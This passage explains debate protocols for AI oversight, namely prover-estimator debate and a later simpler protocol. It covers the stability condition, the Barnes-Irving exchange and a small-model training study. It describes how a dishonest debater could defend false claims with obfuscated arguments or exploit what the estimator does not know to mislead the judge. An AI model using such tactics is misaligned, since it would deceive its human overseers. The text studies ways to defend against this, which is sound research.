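In the second row, Bob's answers about the trials contradict his opening estimate. In the third, he stays consistent by claiming an 80% chance that three of the six trials failed, without saying which. That gives each trial a 60% chance of success. Alice picks one, the person finds that it succeeded, and Alice gains 0.40. Bob loses least by telling the truth from the start.

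Suppose Alice makes a false claim and supports it with 20 steps, all of them necessary. One is wrong, but neither debater knows which. Bob gives the claim a probability of 0% and each step 95%. If Alice picks a step and says that 95% is too low, she gains 0.05 when the step is right and loses 0.95 when it is wrong. The step is right 95% of the time, so she gains nothing on average, and Bob beats the obfuscated argument without finding the mistake.

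### What the theorem guarantees

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras prove that this works more generally. They have since corrected the proof, and what follows uses the corrected condition.

The condition, called stability, limits how much small errors in the subclaims can affect the claim above them. If Bob's probability for every subclaim is off by at most some amount, his probability for the claim can be off by at most *ρ* times that amount. This is the same *ρ* that measures sensitivity in Li and colleagues' protocol, and it is 2 for the winter trials. In a tree with *d* levels of splitting, the theorem has two parts:

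- If Alice is honest, can answer every subclaim correctly and uses only stable splits, she can earn at least 1/*ρ*<sup>*d*+1</sup> on average, however powerful Bob is.
- Whatever strategy Alice uses, there is a strategy for Bob that limits her average to *P*/*ρ*<sup>*d*+1</sup> plus a small amount *η*, where *P* is the share of questions that she answers correctly. Making *η* ten times smaller takes Bob about a hundred times as much computation.

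For the winter trials, the first formula gives 1/2², or 0.25, as in the table. If *η* is small enough, Alice therefore does best by answering nearly every question correctly.

Only the first part needs stability. If an honest argument is unstable, Alice may lose a debate she should have won, but a dishonest Alice still can't benefit. Brown-Cohen and Irving therefore say that the protocol needs stability to be useful but not to be safe.

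The condition excludes many good arguments. Suppose Alice has another argument with 20 necessary steps, and this time all of them are right. Bob says one is wrong but that he doesn't know which. He gives each step a probability of 95%, which is only five points too low, but he gives the true conclusion 0%. With the same weights as before, Alice earns 0.05 instead of 0.25. By contrast, to give the claim about winters a probability of 0%, Bob would have to be off by an average of 50 points per trial.

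For 20 necessary steps, *ρ* is 20. Arranging a proof in more levels keeps *ρ* low, but the reward for honesty still shrinks. With 1,024 necessary steps in ten levels of two, *ρ* is only 2 and the guaranteed reward is 1/2,048. A developer would need very many debates to detect such a small reward in training.

One way to make an argument stable is to support each claim with many separate pieces of evidence and accept what most of them support. The evidence must be independent, unlike the ten safety papers that relied on one theory. The protocol doesn't check for independence, so somebody has to establish it by other means. Stability is therefore not only a matter of usefulness for arguments made stable this way.

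The second part is also weaker than it may seem. It holds only on average over many questions. The proof builds Bob's strategy with a procedure that needs the correct answers at every step, so nobody could run it. The proof therefore shows that a good strategy for Bob exists, but not that training would find it. Bob's computation also grows exponentially with the number of subclaims in each split. With ten subclaims, this growth alone multiplies his computation by at least a million.

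Bob also needs to know as much as Alice. Suppose a false claim depends on two steps, and Alice knows which one is wrong but Bob doesn't. If Bob gives each step a probability of 50%, Alice picks the one that is right and gains 0.50, twice what she gained by being honest about the winter trials. When a reader asked about this case, Irving answered that the two debaters are meant to be the same model or similar ones, and that Bob should be able to see Alice's context or reasoning. The protection fails if Alice is a much stronger model.

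### How much this changes the outlook

In the discussion that followed, Barnes praised the technical work but did not think it should greatly change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for recursive decomposition. She found the paper's title a bit misleading because the protocol doesn't solve the physics examples from 2020. The honest arguments in those debates needed nearly every step to be right, so they were unstable.

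The paper shows that obfuscation can stop an honest debater from winning but never lets a dishonest one win on average. Jacob Pfau, who works with Irving at the UK AI Security Institute, asked why this wasn't a significant update, as he expected it to be news to most people who knew about the problem. Barnes answered that she had always seen it this way. She said a judge could already stop dishonest debaters by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, and the difficulty was doing this without also rejecting honest arguments.

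Irving agreed with Barnes's overall assessment. The original post had already said that the paper didn't settle whether most questions have stable arguments. Barnes is right about the main point, because the protocol still can't distinguish a sound argument with many necessary steps from an obfuscated one. But the paper improves on ignoring suspicious arguments, because it gives a precise condition under which honest arguments win and nobody has to decide in advance which arguments look suspicious.

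Barnes saw two ways recursive decomposition might still succeed. First, the problem may be rare in practice. Her recipe might not work for every claim, and the honest debaters in 2020 might have won more often if they had looked for independent lines of evidence. She gave translation learned without paired texts as a likely exception, since a model may translate a sentence correctly even when there is no short argument for the translation. Second, researchers may find a protocol for recognising when the debaters would know where a mistake was if there were one. A judge could then trust long and fragile arguments in subjects the debaters understand well.

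Both sides wanted more experiments with people. Barnes argued that these should use well-trained judges and test whether debate gives the right answer very reliably, not just whether it does slightly better than some alternative. Irving thought most experiments since 2020 had been too weak to detect the problem.

### A first attempt at training

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models to play the prover and the estimator. Both started as the one-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2. They answered multiple-choice questions about passages that were often several thousand words long, and a stronger model stood in for the human judge.

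Neither the estimator nor the prover improved much in up to 100 rounds of training. The estimator's accuracy stayed at around 60%. The prover usually lost points and hardly changed its behaviour, and its subclaims often had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support. In one debate after training with a three-billion-parameter model, the estimator gave probabilities close to 50% at every level, even though it had the passage. An eight-billion-parameter model did no better, and took four days to train for 120 rounds.

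Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the incentives in the theory and what models learn in training, and argue that the models' small size is not the only cause. The experiment can't establish this. All the models were small by current standards, the trees were shallow, and a model that can't write relevant subclaims will fail under almost any scoring rule. They also trained the estimator to match the judge's verdicts directly instead of using the protocol's rewards. They included no deliberately obfuscated arguments, and they say the results don't refute the theory. The study does show that a developer should check that a model can split claims sensibly before training it to debate.

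### A simpler protocol and a limit

In October 2026, Li and colleagues showed that their simpler protocol works for exactly the same stable problems. In this protocol, Bob either objects that a split is too sensitive or picks a subclaim at random, without estimating any probabilities. He is more likely to pick subclaims that matter more to the conclusion, so he needs to understand how they support the claim, but he doesn't need to know whether any of them is true.

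The new protocol removes several weaknesses of the 2025 protocol, prover–estimator debate. In that protocol, Bob's best strategy depends on Alice's, so a developer has to keep retraining Bob as Alice changes. Now Bob can follow the same instructions against any opponent, and honesty is the best strategy for both sides. The guarantee also applies to every question separately.

Sound arguments still lose if they are too sensitive. Li and colleagues proved that no protocol can do much better just by asking people questions. Their proof makes precise what Barnes and Christiano had concluded from the physics debates.

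A better protocol would therefore need some other source of information. In some proofs about computer programs, the checker gains a great deal by reading the program's code as well as running it, but nobody can read the code for human judgment. Li and colleagues also suggest using the fact that Bob can solve the same problems as Alice, perhaps by exploiting the limits on what she can compute. This resembles Barnes's hope for a protocol that can detect when the debaters would know where a mistake was, but nobody has yet designed one.
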